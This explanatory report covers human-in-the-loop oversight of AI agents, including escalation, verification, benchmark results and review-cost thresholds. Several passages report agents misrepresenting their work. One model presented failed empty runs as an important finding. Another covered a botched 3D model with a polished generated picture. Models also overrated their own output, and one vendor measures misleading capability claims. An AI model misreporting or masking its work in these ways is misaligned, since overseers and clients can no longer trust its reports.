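# Human-in-the-loop work for AI systems: verification, oversight and exception handling

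## What human-in-the-loop work is

Human-in-the-loop work is work a person does because an AI system already in use needs it done. For example, a clerk checks the figures that software has read off a document, a manager approves a payment that the software may not release by itself, somebody goes to a warehouse to count boxes, or an accountant signs for the result. The phrase predates current AI systems, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace it to three fields: aviation, where a pilot supervises automatic controls and steps in to prevent harm; autonomous weapons, where an officer authorises a strike; and machine learning, where people's responses become training material. Someone who uses an AI agent today may fill all three roles at once, while also being the customer who wanted the task done.

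An AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal and carries out many steps towards it, using software tools, without a person directing each step. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) compare two other definitions. OpenAI stresses that agents accomplish tasks independently, while Anthropic stresses that a language model chooses its own steps and tools. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used products, includes a system only if it can reliably make at least three tool calls (single uses of a program, such as a database query) without step-by-step instructions, can change things on a computer as well as read them, and can handle vague requests.

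Not all work that combines people and AI is human-in-the-loop work. A doctor who reads an AI's suggestion and then makes the diagnosis herself is doing her own job with an extra tool. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) calls this arrangement "AI-in-the-loop" and distinguishes it from systems in which the agent makes the routine decisions and brings in a person for the rest. The distinction is blurry because any time the doctor spends checking the suggestion is work that exists only because of the AI.

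### Five jobs

In human-in-the-loop work, a person has to set the goal, which covers what the agent is for, what it may spend or touch, and when it must stop. A person also has to do the verification, which means checking whether finished or proposed AI work is correct and fit for its purpose. Finally, a person has to decide exceptions, the cases that the AI system cannot or may not settle alone. When the system hands an exception to a person, this is called an escalation. One common form is the approval request, in which an agent pauses to ask a person for permission before it acts.

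People also supply what the software lacks. This may be hands and eyes in a physical place, or local knowledge, meaning facts about a particular place, firm, customer or moment that nobody has written down where an AI system can read them. Finally, people take responsibility for the result, which means answering to a court, a regulator or a customer when it is wrong.

In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence on how people and AI perform together and arrived at nearly the same list, without the physical work: specification, exception handling, evaluation and accountability. They also object to using "judgment" for both goal-setting and checking. The skill of checking may fade without practice, a worry that goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", but it is less clear that people forget what they want when a machine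 does the work. Goal-setting and checking do overlap in the working day when a person manages agents by writing their standing instructions, monitoring them and checking their output. "Meta-work" is a convenient name for the time spent this way.

### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a building supplies wholesaler receives 10,000 supplier invoices a month and has an AI agent pay them. The company and its figures are invented, but the procedures are ordinary.

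Before the agent pays anything, the finance manager sets its limits. It may pay only suppliers on an approved list, may ignore price differences below 2%, and must ask before any payment above $25,000. Limits like these go out of date. In a worked example in *TRACE* (2026), an agent handles a $45,000 invoice under a written procedure that treats anything below $50,000 as standard. The company now requires a procurement review above $25,000, but nobody has updated the document. The supplier's database entry is flagged for procurement review, but the agent misses the flag because the procedure does not include that check.

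An invoice arrives by email. The agent reads it, checks for duplicates, and compares it with the purchase order, which records what the wholesaler ordered, and the goods receipt, which records what arrived. Accountants call this comparison a three-way match. If the documents agree, the agent schedules the payment. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) describes a group of specialised agents that handles this whole process, from reading the PDF to timing the payment to get early-payment discounts.

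Suppose 9,500 of the 10,000 invoices go through this way. The other 500 are exceptions, so the exception rate, the share of cases that become exceptions, is 5%. If a person spends 12 minutes on each exception, the work takes 100 hours a month, more than half of a full-time job.

About 100 of the 500 are sound invoices that exceed the limit. For example, a crane-hire firm bills $45,000, everything matches, and the agent sends the finance manager an approval request. She remembers the job, finds the amount plausible and approves it within a minute.

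Most of the others are mismatches. In one, the wholesaler ordered 100 drills and the supplier billed for 100, but the warehouse rejected eight damaged ones and corrected its receipt to 92. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a set of tests for agents, contains a similar trap, in which a receipt is changed to reflect rejected units and no longer matches the invoice. The agent can find the discrepancy, but an accounts clerk decides whether to pay for 92, hold the invoice, or pay in full and claim a credit, because the choice depends on how the wholesaler wants to treat this supplier.

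To decide, she calls the supplier. Software can place calls too, but the clerk knows to ask the dispatcher, not the billing department. The dispatcher tells her that eight replacements left that morning, which no database had recorded, so she holds the invoice until Thursday. For a load of tiles, even a call doesn't help. The supplier insists there were 40 pallets, the receipt shows 38, and somebody has to go to the warehouse and count.

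The 9,500 invoices that went through may contain mistakes, so a second clerk checks the payments against the documents. The catch rate, the share of AI mistakes that a human reviewer notices, measures her success. If 95 payments are wrong and she checks all 9,500 with a catch rate of 60%, she finds 57 mistakes and misses the other 38. One cause of a lower catch rate is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking.

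The finance director signs the accounts at the end of the year. She is responsible for all 120,000 of the year's invoices, though she has looked at perhaps a few dozen.

Real systems can involve more checking than this. In April 2025 Uber, which receives invoices in more than 25 languages, described a system that extracted invoice data with 90% accuracy overall and 99.5% accuracy on about a third of invoices. Staff compared the extracted data with the original PDF on one screen before an invoice went on to approval and payment. Handling time fell by 70% and costs by 25–30%. The system ran on GPT-4, which is now several generations old, so the accuracy figures are a poor guide to current agents, but the division of labour between the system and staff is less dated.

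### Before, during and after

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) separates human roles by what the process does if the person contributes nothing. The finance manager who approves the crane hire is "in" the loop and works as a gate, because the payment cannot leave until she signs, even if she signs without reading. A colleague who watches payments leave on a screen is "on" the loop and works as a switch, since payments go out without him but he can redirect them. The clerk who goes through last month's payments has a different power from both.

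A person on the loop may watch in real time and stop a payment before it leaves, or she may review it afterwards, when she can only try to recover the money and correct the agent's instructions for next month. The difference is whether she can still prevent the mistake, however much time has passed. She still can when a batch of payments is held from Monday to Friday for review. Baum and Laux add a form of oversight that happens in advance, when somebody sets the boundaries within which the system will operate, as the finance manager did with her $25,000 limit. They reserve "human-in-the-loop" for the gate. In its broad sense, human-in-the-loop work includes all of these positions, since each takes up somebody's time.

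According to the marketing-technology newsletter chiefmartec (2026), the right position for a person in a given case depends on how uncertain the answer is, how much damage a mistake would do and how easily someone could undo it. When a mistake is easy to undo, the person can check the work later. If the wholesaler pays a regular supplier twice, it can deduct the money from the next bill, so a monthly review is enough. Money sent to a fraudster's account rarely comes back, so a change of bank details warrants a gate. The newsletter also notes that knowing a human is involved tells us little, because "in the loop" covers both an intern who ticks a box in 15 seconds and an expert who wrestles with a decision for 45 minutes.

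Companies sometimes move people from one position to another. Uber Freight, a logistics business, used to have staff review nearly every document in its payment process. It then made automatic approval the default, which it says freed 2,500 hours of staff time for complex and escalated cases. Individual users make a similar shift as they gain experience. Anthropic reports in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that new users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, let it run without approving its actions in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners (a turn is one stretch of the agent's work between starting and stopping). Anthropic concludes that experienced users have switched from approving actions to watching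 the agent. This is plausible, but the number of interruptions doesn't measure how closely they watched the rest of the time.

Two more terms come from work with driverless vehicles and robots. In remote assistance, a person advises a vehicle or robot from a distance while it keeps control of its own movement. The supervision ratio is the number of agents, vehicles or robots per person on duty. For example, if one clerk watches four payment agents, the ratio is four to one.

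### Running a system and training one

People also use "human-in-the-loop" for labelling, the preparation of examples from which a model learns. Labelling falls outside the definition above because it affects a future model rather than the current model's output. For example, if a worker stops marking the totals on old invoices, next year's model may be worse at finding them. Correcting a total that the current model misread is human-in-the-loop work, because without the correction a supplier gets the wrong amount today.

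Tubaro, Casilli and Coville (2020), in *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator*, drew this distinction after studying French platforms for micro-work (very short online tasks paid by the piece). They call the labelling "preparation" and find two other functions once a system is in use. In "verification", people check its outputs; three African workers they interviewed did this for French clients' scanned invoices. In "impersonation", people do part or all of what the AI system is supposed to do. The same service can involve both, as at Julie Desk, a French start-up with an email assistant that scheduled meetings. Its software handled about 80% of the work correctly, people corrected the other 20%, and an operator approved every reply before it went out.

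Labelling and running work are counted together partly because the same platforms sell both, often to the same clients and with the same workers. Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri's book *Ghost Work* treats them as one hidden workforce. Tubaro and colleagues found that the platforms did not list output-checking as a separate service, partly because customers might feel deceived if they learned that people were behind a supposedly automatic product. A single correction can also serve both purposes. The invoice-software firm PredictAP retrains its models every day on corrections made by its customers' accountants, according to Northeastern University's *Learning from Accountants* (2026), whose author works with the firm. An accountant who fixes a supplier code is therefore both completing an invoice and labelling a training example.

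The difference still matters when measuring the work. Demand for labelling depends on how many models companies are building and how they train them, while demand for work on running systems depends on how many cases those systems handle and how many of those cases need a person.

### Why the agent needs a person

An AI agent may need a person because it cannot do the task, because people cannot trust its result without checking it, or because a rule requires a person. Progress in AI affects each of these reasons differently.

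A person has to count the tiles because the AI cannot. Better AI removes such cases one task at a time, and tests can track this progress. The Remote Labor Index, for instance, gives AI systems real freelance projects and reports an automation rate, the share of projects on which judges find the AI's result at least as good as the paid professional's. But an improvement helps only if it supplies the missing ability. A model that reasons better about invoices still cannot see the warehouse floor, while a cheap camera over the loading bay might be enough.

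Distrust is harder to reduce, because accuracy alone does not remove it. An agent could pay 99.9% of 10,000 invoices correctly and still need a checker if nobody had established that figure or could say which ten were wrong. Evidence of accuracy reduces the need for checking. Uber planned to drop human review for the kinds of invoice on which its system had a record of 100% accuracy, and an energy-industry interviewee in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) expected to "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew. A checker may eventually make decisions worse. Margondai and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which found that when the AI was better than the person, adding the person led to worse decisions than the AI made alone. Most of those experiments used much simpler systems than today's agents, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

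When a rule requires a person, that requirement stays until somebody changes the rule, however accurate the system is. National law requires one defence project in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* to keep a person responsible for lethal decisions. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list nine purposes that lawmakers may have in requiring a person. Several have nothing to do with better decisions: respecting the dignity of the person affected, deliberately slowing the process, preserving jobs, and having somebody to hold liable. The last can produce a "liability sponge", their borrowed term for a person who takes the blame without having had the power to prevent the harm. A finance director who signs for 120,000 invoices she had no means of checking would come close. Some rules are easier to change than others. For example, the wholesaler can raise its $25,000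 limit in an afternoon but cannot rewrite company law.

Setting the agent's limits fits this scheme badly. An agent could probably draft sensible limits for itself, but the limits reflect how much risk the wholesaler's owners want to take, and the owners should decide that.

The reason for involving a person can also change. Crootof and colleagues recount how Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse claimants of fraud and seize their wages and tax refunds with no person involved. An audit found that 93% of those accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of accusations that involved a human reviewer. After a class-action lawsuit, the state committed to involving a person in every finding of fraud, so even a successor to MIDAS that made hardly any mistakes would still need a person.

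## Which tasks AI agents still do badly

The simplest reason for involving a person is that the AI cannot do the task. Several groups now measure how often agents fail by giving them the kind of work people are paid to do. Scores on academic problems poorly predict how well agents do this work. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for one of the strongest models of 2026, the model scores 98% on research-level mathematics problems and 41% on AutomationBench, a test of routine office jobs such as updating customer records.

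### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 freelance projects, each with the client's brief, the input files and the finished work of a paid professional. To build it, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025, *Remote Labor Index*) recruited 358 experienced freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41. After several rounds of review, they kept fewer than half of the 550 projects they had collected. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, though a few very long ones raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633. Much of the work is visual, such as 3D models, floor plans and animated advertisements.

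The agent receives the brief and the files and submits its result. Three human judges then compare that result with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The project counts towards the automation rate if a majority say yes. The judges took 11 minutes per project on average and agreed 94% of the time.

In October 2025 the best agent, a commercial product called Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Those projects were worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, so it had succeeded mostly on the cheaper ones. Across all the agents, the judges found that 46% of results were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete, 18% had corrupted or unusable files and 15% were inconsistent across files (a result could have several faults). One agent handed in eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes. In another project,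 a house looked different from one 3D view to the next. The few successes were mainly in sound editing, logos and other images, report writing and interactive charts.

The scores have risen quickly since then. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation that developed the index with the data company Scale AI, reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Fable 5's score was still the highest on the leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, in July 2026. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, and OpenAI has released its GPT-6 models, so the best agents of December 2026 would probably score higher.

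Even so, Fable 5 failed on about five projects in six. In one failed project, the client wanted a 3D model of an existing engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's ring looked much better than those of earlier models, but up close the prongs holding the stone were rounded lumps, too crude for a jeweller to deliver to a client.

### Office work

Agents do far better at documents and spreadsheets. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test, covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, based on their own work. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quote for a customer; in another, a government employee has to answer a question about a pension plan. According to the research group Epoch AI, an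 expert in the field ranks the AI's result against a human professional's without knowing which is which. The score usually reported adds the AI's wins and ties.

By February 2026 the top score on GDPval was 74%, according to *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI (Brand and Burnham, 2026). GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of comparisons and tied 14%, so the expert still preferred the human's work about a quarter of the time. The score doesn't show how bad the losing results were, since a quote with the wrong price and a quote with an ugly layout each count as one loss. Newer models may well score higher, but OpenAI left GDPval out of its results for GPT-6 Astra.

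In the same month, the top score on the Remote Labor Index was only 4%. The main difference is probably what the agents have to produce. GDPval tasks mostly require text and Microsoft Office files, while Remote Labor Index tasks mostly require things that a client will look at or listen to. A company should therefore take little notice of the Remote Labor Index when judging whether an agent can write its compliance reports, or of GDPval when judging whether it can produce kitchen designs to sell.

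In both tests, the agent also gets all the information it needs and nothing else, which rarely happens in an office. Agents do worse when they have to find the information first. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built AA-Briefcase to imitate long office projects, with the facts scattered over thousands of chat messages, emails, meeting transcripts and data files. Fable 5 had the highest score in June 2026, yet it met every criterion on just 3% of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. That is a severe standard, and plenty of competent employees would miss one or two criteria. On 31 of the 91 tasks, however, no model met even half the criteria, which is stronger evidence that agents do this work badly.

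AutomationBench comes closest to the invoice agent's work. According to Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, each task creates a small simulated company with customer records, emails and spreadsheets, and gives the agent a request that an operations employee might receive. Grading is based only on the state of the company's data afterwards, so an agent gains nothing by falsely reporting that it has updated a record. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 18%, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 41%. GPT-6.2 Astra now leads on the human resources tasks with 43%.

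### Epoch AI's own jobs

In October 2026, Epoch AI also tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and roughly the context a new employee would get (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It had one attempt and no human help. The score is the share of Epoch's requirements for a human employee that the result met. The highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

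Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six newer models, whose work was graded by hand. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of an outside contractor in analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on the index in which Epoch combines many benchmarks. A company choosing between them by that index would have had no reason to expect this gap.

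An agent that meets 65% of the requirements saves less than 65% of the work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Epoch would have rejected or sent back for revision every one of the October results if an employee had submitted them. Somebody still has to find and fix each fault, and the requirements the models met may have been the easy ones.

The finding that no model met the standard on any task also partly reflects how Epoch chooses the tasks. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If it keeps removing the tasks that models master, models will keep failing the test however much they improve. The test is also small and applies one employer's standards, so I wouldn't read much into a difference of a few points.

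### Long tasks and small errors

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, and the agent itself may finish much sooner. Most of the tasks are in software. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reports that time horizons have been doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

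An agent with a 27-hour time horizon fails half of its attempts at 27-hour tasks, so a company that gives it such tasks still needs someone to find the failures. METR's tasks have answers that are easy to check, and a programmer with a similar task can rerun the agent until the code passes its tests. A wholesaler can't use this method to pay a supplier, because every attempt would be an actual payment.

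The time horizon is also a poor guide to how long a task can be if the agent has to succeed nearly every time. If the risk of failure is the same in every hour, the chance of success on a task of *t* hours is 0.5 raised to the power *t*/27. The task can then be about 4 hours long for a 90% chance of success, but only about 23 minutes for a 99% chance.

If an agent gets each step of a task right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it gets *n* steps in a row right with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% reliability per step, its chance of getting through 100 steps without a mistake is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

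| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

In the invented example of the wholesaler, the agent paid 95 of 9,500 invoices wrongly. An agent that needs ten steps per invoice and gets 99.9% of steps right would get about that many invoices wrong.

The steps in a real task are not independent, which can raise or lower the chance of success. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps correctly, but this rises to 61% if it notices and repairs half of its mistakes. Mistakes also tend to cluster, because a case that confuses the agent once will probably confuse it again, and this leaves more of the other cases free of errors. However, an agent that misreads a supplier's name in the second step may carry out the next 98 steps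 correctly, but for the wrong company.

When the Center for AI Safety grouped Remote Labor Index projects by how long the professional had needed, agents' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly with length. This suggests that small errors piling up aren't the main problem, since they would make agents fail more often on longer projects. Agents still can't do some jobs that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music or playtesting a video game in real time, but they finish some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. The center concludes that time horizons describe coding well but don't suit the work in this index.

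I think agents fail on these projects mostly because they lack a particular ability. An agent that cannot hear whether a tune is right will fail on a short transcription as surely as on a long one. Giving agents the short jobs and people the long ones may be sensible for code, but it could be exactly the wrong way round for a mix of design, sound and office work.

A model that can answer a question correctly may not do so every time. Kelly and colleagues (2026), a group at Google, tested this in *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that people find easy, built from ones that some model had already got wrong. On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly. Their average fell to 86% when a question counted as correct only if the model got it right on every repeated try and close variant. The researchers argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best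 performance without showing its worst.

A buyer can't judge how reliable an agent is from one successful trial of each task. If a finance manager gives an agent one invoice of each kind and it handles all of them, she has seen only that it can succeed. To learn how often it fails, she would have to give it the same kinds of invoice many times, with small changes in layout and wording.

### Seeing and operating software

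In *Humanity's First Exam*, errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped far less with visual questions than with text questions. This makes sense if the model has misread the picture, because any further reasoning then starts from wrong facts.

AI models still do badly on some office tasks that involve looking at documents. Surge AI, which sells training data to AI developers, had doctors, lawyers, insurance adjusters and other professionals write 100 tasks based on the documents they use, such as loan agreements, wiring diagrams and hospital discharge summaries. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is no longer OpenAI's best model, scored 31%, though it gets 95% on a well-known set of graduate-level science questions. Surge AI has a commercial interest in showing what models lack, but OpenAI itself reported the 31% score.

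Many jobs also require the agent to use graphical programs designed for people. It takes a screenshot, decides where to click or what to type, and takes another screenshot to see what happened. The Center for AI Safety considers this the weakest skill of the agents it tested in mid-2026. GPT-5.5 avoided the problem in one project, where the client had asked for a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures made from it. The agent used an image generator to make a good-looking picture, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was a misshapen block with no surface detail. A client would have discovered this only on opening the model file. The center also tried an automated judge in place of people, but it rated the newest AI models far too highly, partly because it also struggles to use such programs.

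This weakness is shrinking. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 93% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding the right item on the crowded screens of professional software, compared with 77% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whole tasks on a computer, GPT-6 Astra scores 73% in about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scores 66% in about 75. OSWorld 2.0 gives partial credit for unfinished work, so GPT-6 Astra must complete fewer than 73% of the tasks.

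### Judging their own work

Mazeika and colleagues traced many of AI agents' failures in 2025 to their inability to check and correct their own results, especially in architecture, games and websites, where checking means looking at the work and trying it out. By contrast, a freelancer who plays back a video and finds that it stops after eight seconds will fix it before the client sees it.

For its 2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety added a second agent as a critic because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work. The critic opens the files, compares them with the brief and lists the problems, and the first agent revises the work until the critic approves it or the budget runs out. The center found that the critic improved the results, but clients would still have rejected about 84% of Fable 5's projects.

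An agent can also misunderstand its own mistake. In one of Epoch AI's October tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Hong and colleagues report that it then presented these empty runs as an important finding about what the models could do. Someone who read only the write-up would have learned something false, even if its arithmetic was correct. In the November round, Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people.

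More effort by the agent does not reliably solve the problem, because an agent that overrates its work may stop improving it too soon and not ask for help. The invoice agent can pass a mismatch to the clerk because a rule can detect that the documents disagree. If it misreads an invoice and judges the result correct, it raises no exception, and only a separate check will find the mistake.

By OpenAI's own measure, GPT-6 Astra makes misleading claims about what it can do in 4% of test cases, down from 12% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But a model could improve on this measure without getting better at recognizing that a chart is unreadable.

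### Choosing what matters

Some results are correct but still not good enough. In one example from Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a set of tests built around tax work, Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for her taxes. Home sellers can exclude up to $250,000 of gains from tax if they lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. The agent correctly told her that either date would meet this requirement, but didn't mention that she would stop meeting it around the end of August 2027. A good accountant would have warned her, without being asked, that she could lose the whole exclusion if a sale fell through and selling took some months longer.

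Epoch AI saw a similar weakness when it asked Fable 5.1 for a graphic and gave it many examples of Epoch's house style. The model crammed so much information into the chart that its point was hard to see, while Epoch's own designer drew a clean, simple chart. In research, models also reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Mantell and Stewart say models generally do well on well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, and poorly on open-ended ones.

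Defining the task better can help. If Anna's accountant had told the agent to list every deadline that could affect the exclusion, it would probably have found the one in August 2027. But writing that instruction requires already knowing what matters, which is the hard part of the job. Instructions also cannot cover everything. Mazeika and colleagues first tried to grade projects with detailed checklists but abandoned them because a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional work.

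I expect this weakness to outlast the trouble agents have using screens. A developer can tell at once whether an agent clicked the right button, and can train it on millions of such examples. But experts disagree about whether a report put the right finding first, and the answer depends on who will read it.

### How far to trust the scores

These scores go out of date quickly. The best result on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold in less than a year, and OpenAI more than doubled its score on AutomationBench from one model to the next. A manager who decided in late 2025 that agents were useless for some job should test them again and expect to repeat the test every few months.

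Poor test conditions can also make agents look worse than they are. Brand and Burnham point out that in the first round of the Remote Labor Index, agents had one hour per project and few of the programs a designer would use. The set-up ran on Linux, where Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't work, so the agents used weaker substitutes. By mid-2026, each agent had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a powerful graphics chip where the project needed one. Each also had a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to use. The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore reflects better conditions as well as better models.

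Most of the recent progress probably comes from the models, since better conditions alone did little. Claude Opus 4.5 had more time and more software than the first agents but still reached only about 4%. In mid-2026, three models with the critic and the longer time limit ranged from 6% to 16%.

On the other hand, the tests may be too easy to represent whole jobs. In GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, the agent works from a single set of instructions and submits its result once. Most employees also ask questions, work with incomplete answers, show drafts to other people and deal with customers who change their minds. They have to know their company's policies and plans too. The Remote Labor Index excludes physical work and projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team, so an agent that scored 100% on it could still be a poor project manager or tutor.

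Most work has no such test. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matches 29 AI benchmarks with the 923 occupations in a US government database. Only 208 of those occupations, including 12 of the 89 for healthcare practitioners, have a task that at least five benchmark questions cover. Mercor, which makes benchmarks itself, counts only public tests that models haven't yet mastered, so AI may already do some of the uncovered work well.

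I think the objection about self-contained tasks matters most for human-in-the-loop work. Faster progress and better set-ups will raise the scores, but a high score on isolated tasks would mainly change how people spend their time. Brand and Burnham expect workers to do less of the work themselves and spend more of the day planning it, handing it to agents and checking the results, much as programmers already do.

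## How a case gets sent to a person

Agents tend to overrate their own work, so a company cannot rely only on them to ask for help when they need it. Having a person check every result would use up much of the time the agent saves. A case can reach a person because a fixed rule sends it there, because the system is uncertain, or because somebody steps in unasked.

A fixed rule lists the features that send a case to a person. The wholesaler's agent, for example, must ask a person before making any payment above $25,000, however sure it is of the invoice. Other rules cover actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting a database, or certain customers, such as a hospital that cannot go without a delivery. According to the AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* page, that programming agent also needs permission to run commands, edit files or read files outside the folder it started in. Such rules are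 easy to write and audit, but they stop sound cases like the crane hire and miss a $900 payment to the wrong supplier.

With an uncertainty trigger, the system estimates the chance that its answer is wrong and sends the case to a person if the estimate is too high. The estimate may come from the probabilities a model gives to its possible answers, or from how often repeated attempts disagree. A driverless car does much the same when it calls for help at a confusing road closure.

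A person may also step in without being asked. For example, a colleague watching the payments may see the same supplier's name twice and stop the second payment. This can catch a mistake that broke no rule and raised no doubt, but it works only while someone is watching.

### When a review is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that the agent's result is wrong, *L* the loss if a wrong result goes through, *c* the catch rate and *k* the cost of a review. Without a review, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With one, the company pays *k* and the reviewer still misses a share 1 − *c* of the mistakes, so the expected cost is *k* + *p* × (1 − *c*) × *L*. The review is worthwhile if

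*p* × *L* > *k* + *p* × (1 − *c*) × *L*, which simplifies to *p* × *c* × *L* > *k*.

The left side of the simplified rule is the loss a review is expected to prevent. Dividing both sides by *c* × *L* gives the escalation threshold, *k* / (*c* × *L*). Suppose a review at the wholesaler costs $4 (six minutes of a clerk's time at $40 an hour), a wrong payment costs $200 on average to correct, and the clerk catches 80% of mistakes. The threshold is then 4 / (0.8 × 200), or 2.5%, and the agent should pass on any invoice with a higher chance of error.

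| Catch rate | Loss of $50 | Loss of $200 | Loss of $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2.5% | 0.25% |
| 60% | 13.3% | 3.3% | 0.33% |
| 40% | 20% | 5% | 0.5% |

The threshold falls to a tenth if the loss is ten times as large, and doubles if the catch rate halves. A reviewer who misses most mistakes prevents little loss for the same $4, so the company should send her fewer cases and protect the rest another way.

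The rule also explains why limits on amounts make sense. If a mistake on the $45,000 crane hire could lose the whole sum, the threshold is about 0.011%, or one in 9,000. The wholesaler cannot know whether its agent is that reliable on large payments, so it may as well have a person check all of them. The same reasoning supports rules about irreversible actions, because a mistake that nobody can undo usually costs more.

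For smaller invoices, an estimate for each case is more useful than an average. In the earlier example, 95 of 9,500 payments were wrong, which is 1% and below the threshold. Checking all 9,500 would cost $38,000 and, at a catch rate of 80%, prevent $15,200 of losses. Suppose 50 of the 95 mistakes are among 1,000 invoices from new suppliers with unfamiliar layouts. Checking only those 1,000 would cost $4,000 and prevent $8,000 of losses.

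Each review takes up a reviewer's paid time and delays the other cases in her queue. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models this problem for someone like a procurement manager whose agents each handle a different purchase. An agent can search for a missing fact itself, which spares the manager an interruption if it succeeds, or it can ask early and continue with other parts of the task while it waits. It can also withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. In this model, agents with more work they can do while waiting may ask sooner, which increases the demand on the manager.

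The same paper gives the example of OpenTable, a restaurant-booking company that can adjust the escalation thresholds of its customer-service agents when staff are short. The cost rule supports this. If the wholesaler's clerk is so busy that taking one more invoice means dropping a review worth $10, reviewing that invoice really costs $14 and the threshold rises to 8.75%.

The rule doesn't account for the chance that a reviewer will "correct" an invoice that was right, which makes reviews worth less. Reviewers may also catch fewer mistakes as the number of requests grows, so *c* depends partly on the threshold. Because the rule uses average losses, a company that one bad payment could ruin should set its threshold lower than the formula suggests.

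### From the reject option to learning to defer

In 1970, long before AI agents, C. K. Chow studied the trade-off between how many cases a program declines to answer and how accurate it is on the rest. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) describes the framework that grew out of this work, known as the reject option, in which every rejection carries the same fixed penalty. If the penalty is 1 for a mistake and *d* for a rejection, the program should answer only when it is at least 1 − *d* confident.

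At the wholesaler, a review costs $4 and a mistake costs $200, a ratio of 2%. If the clerk caught every mistake, the cost rule would have the agent pay an invoice without review only when it was at least 98% confident. The threshold above was 2.5% because the clerk misses a fifth of the mistakes.

The reject option doesn't account for how likely the person is to get a particular case right. Suppose the agent has an 80% chance of reading a Polish invoice correctly, and the clerk, who knows no Polish, has a 60% chance. Handing over the invoice makes a mistake more likely. On a smudged delivery note, the agent may be 95% likely to be right and the clerk, who knows the driver's handwriting, 99%. The clerk should get the delivery note, even though the agent is more confident about it than about the invoice.

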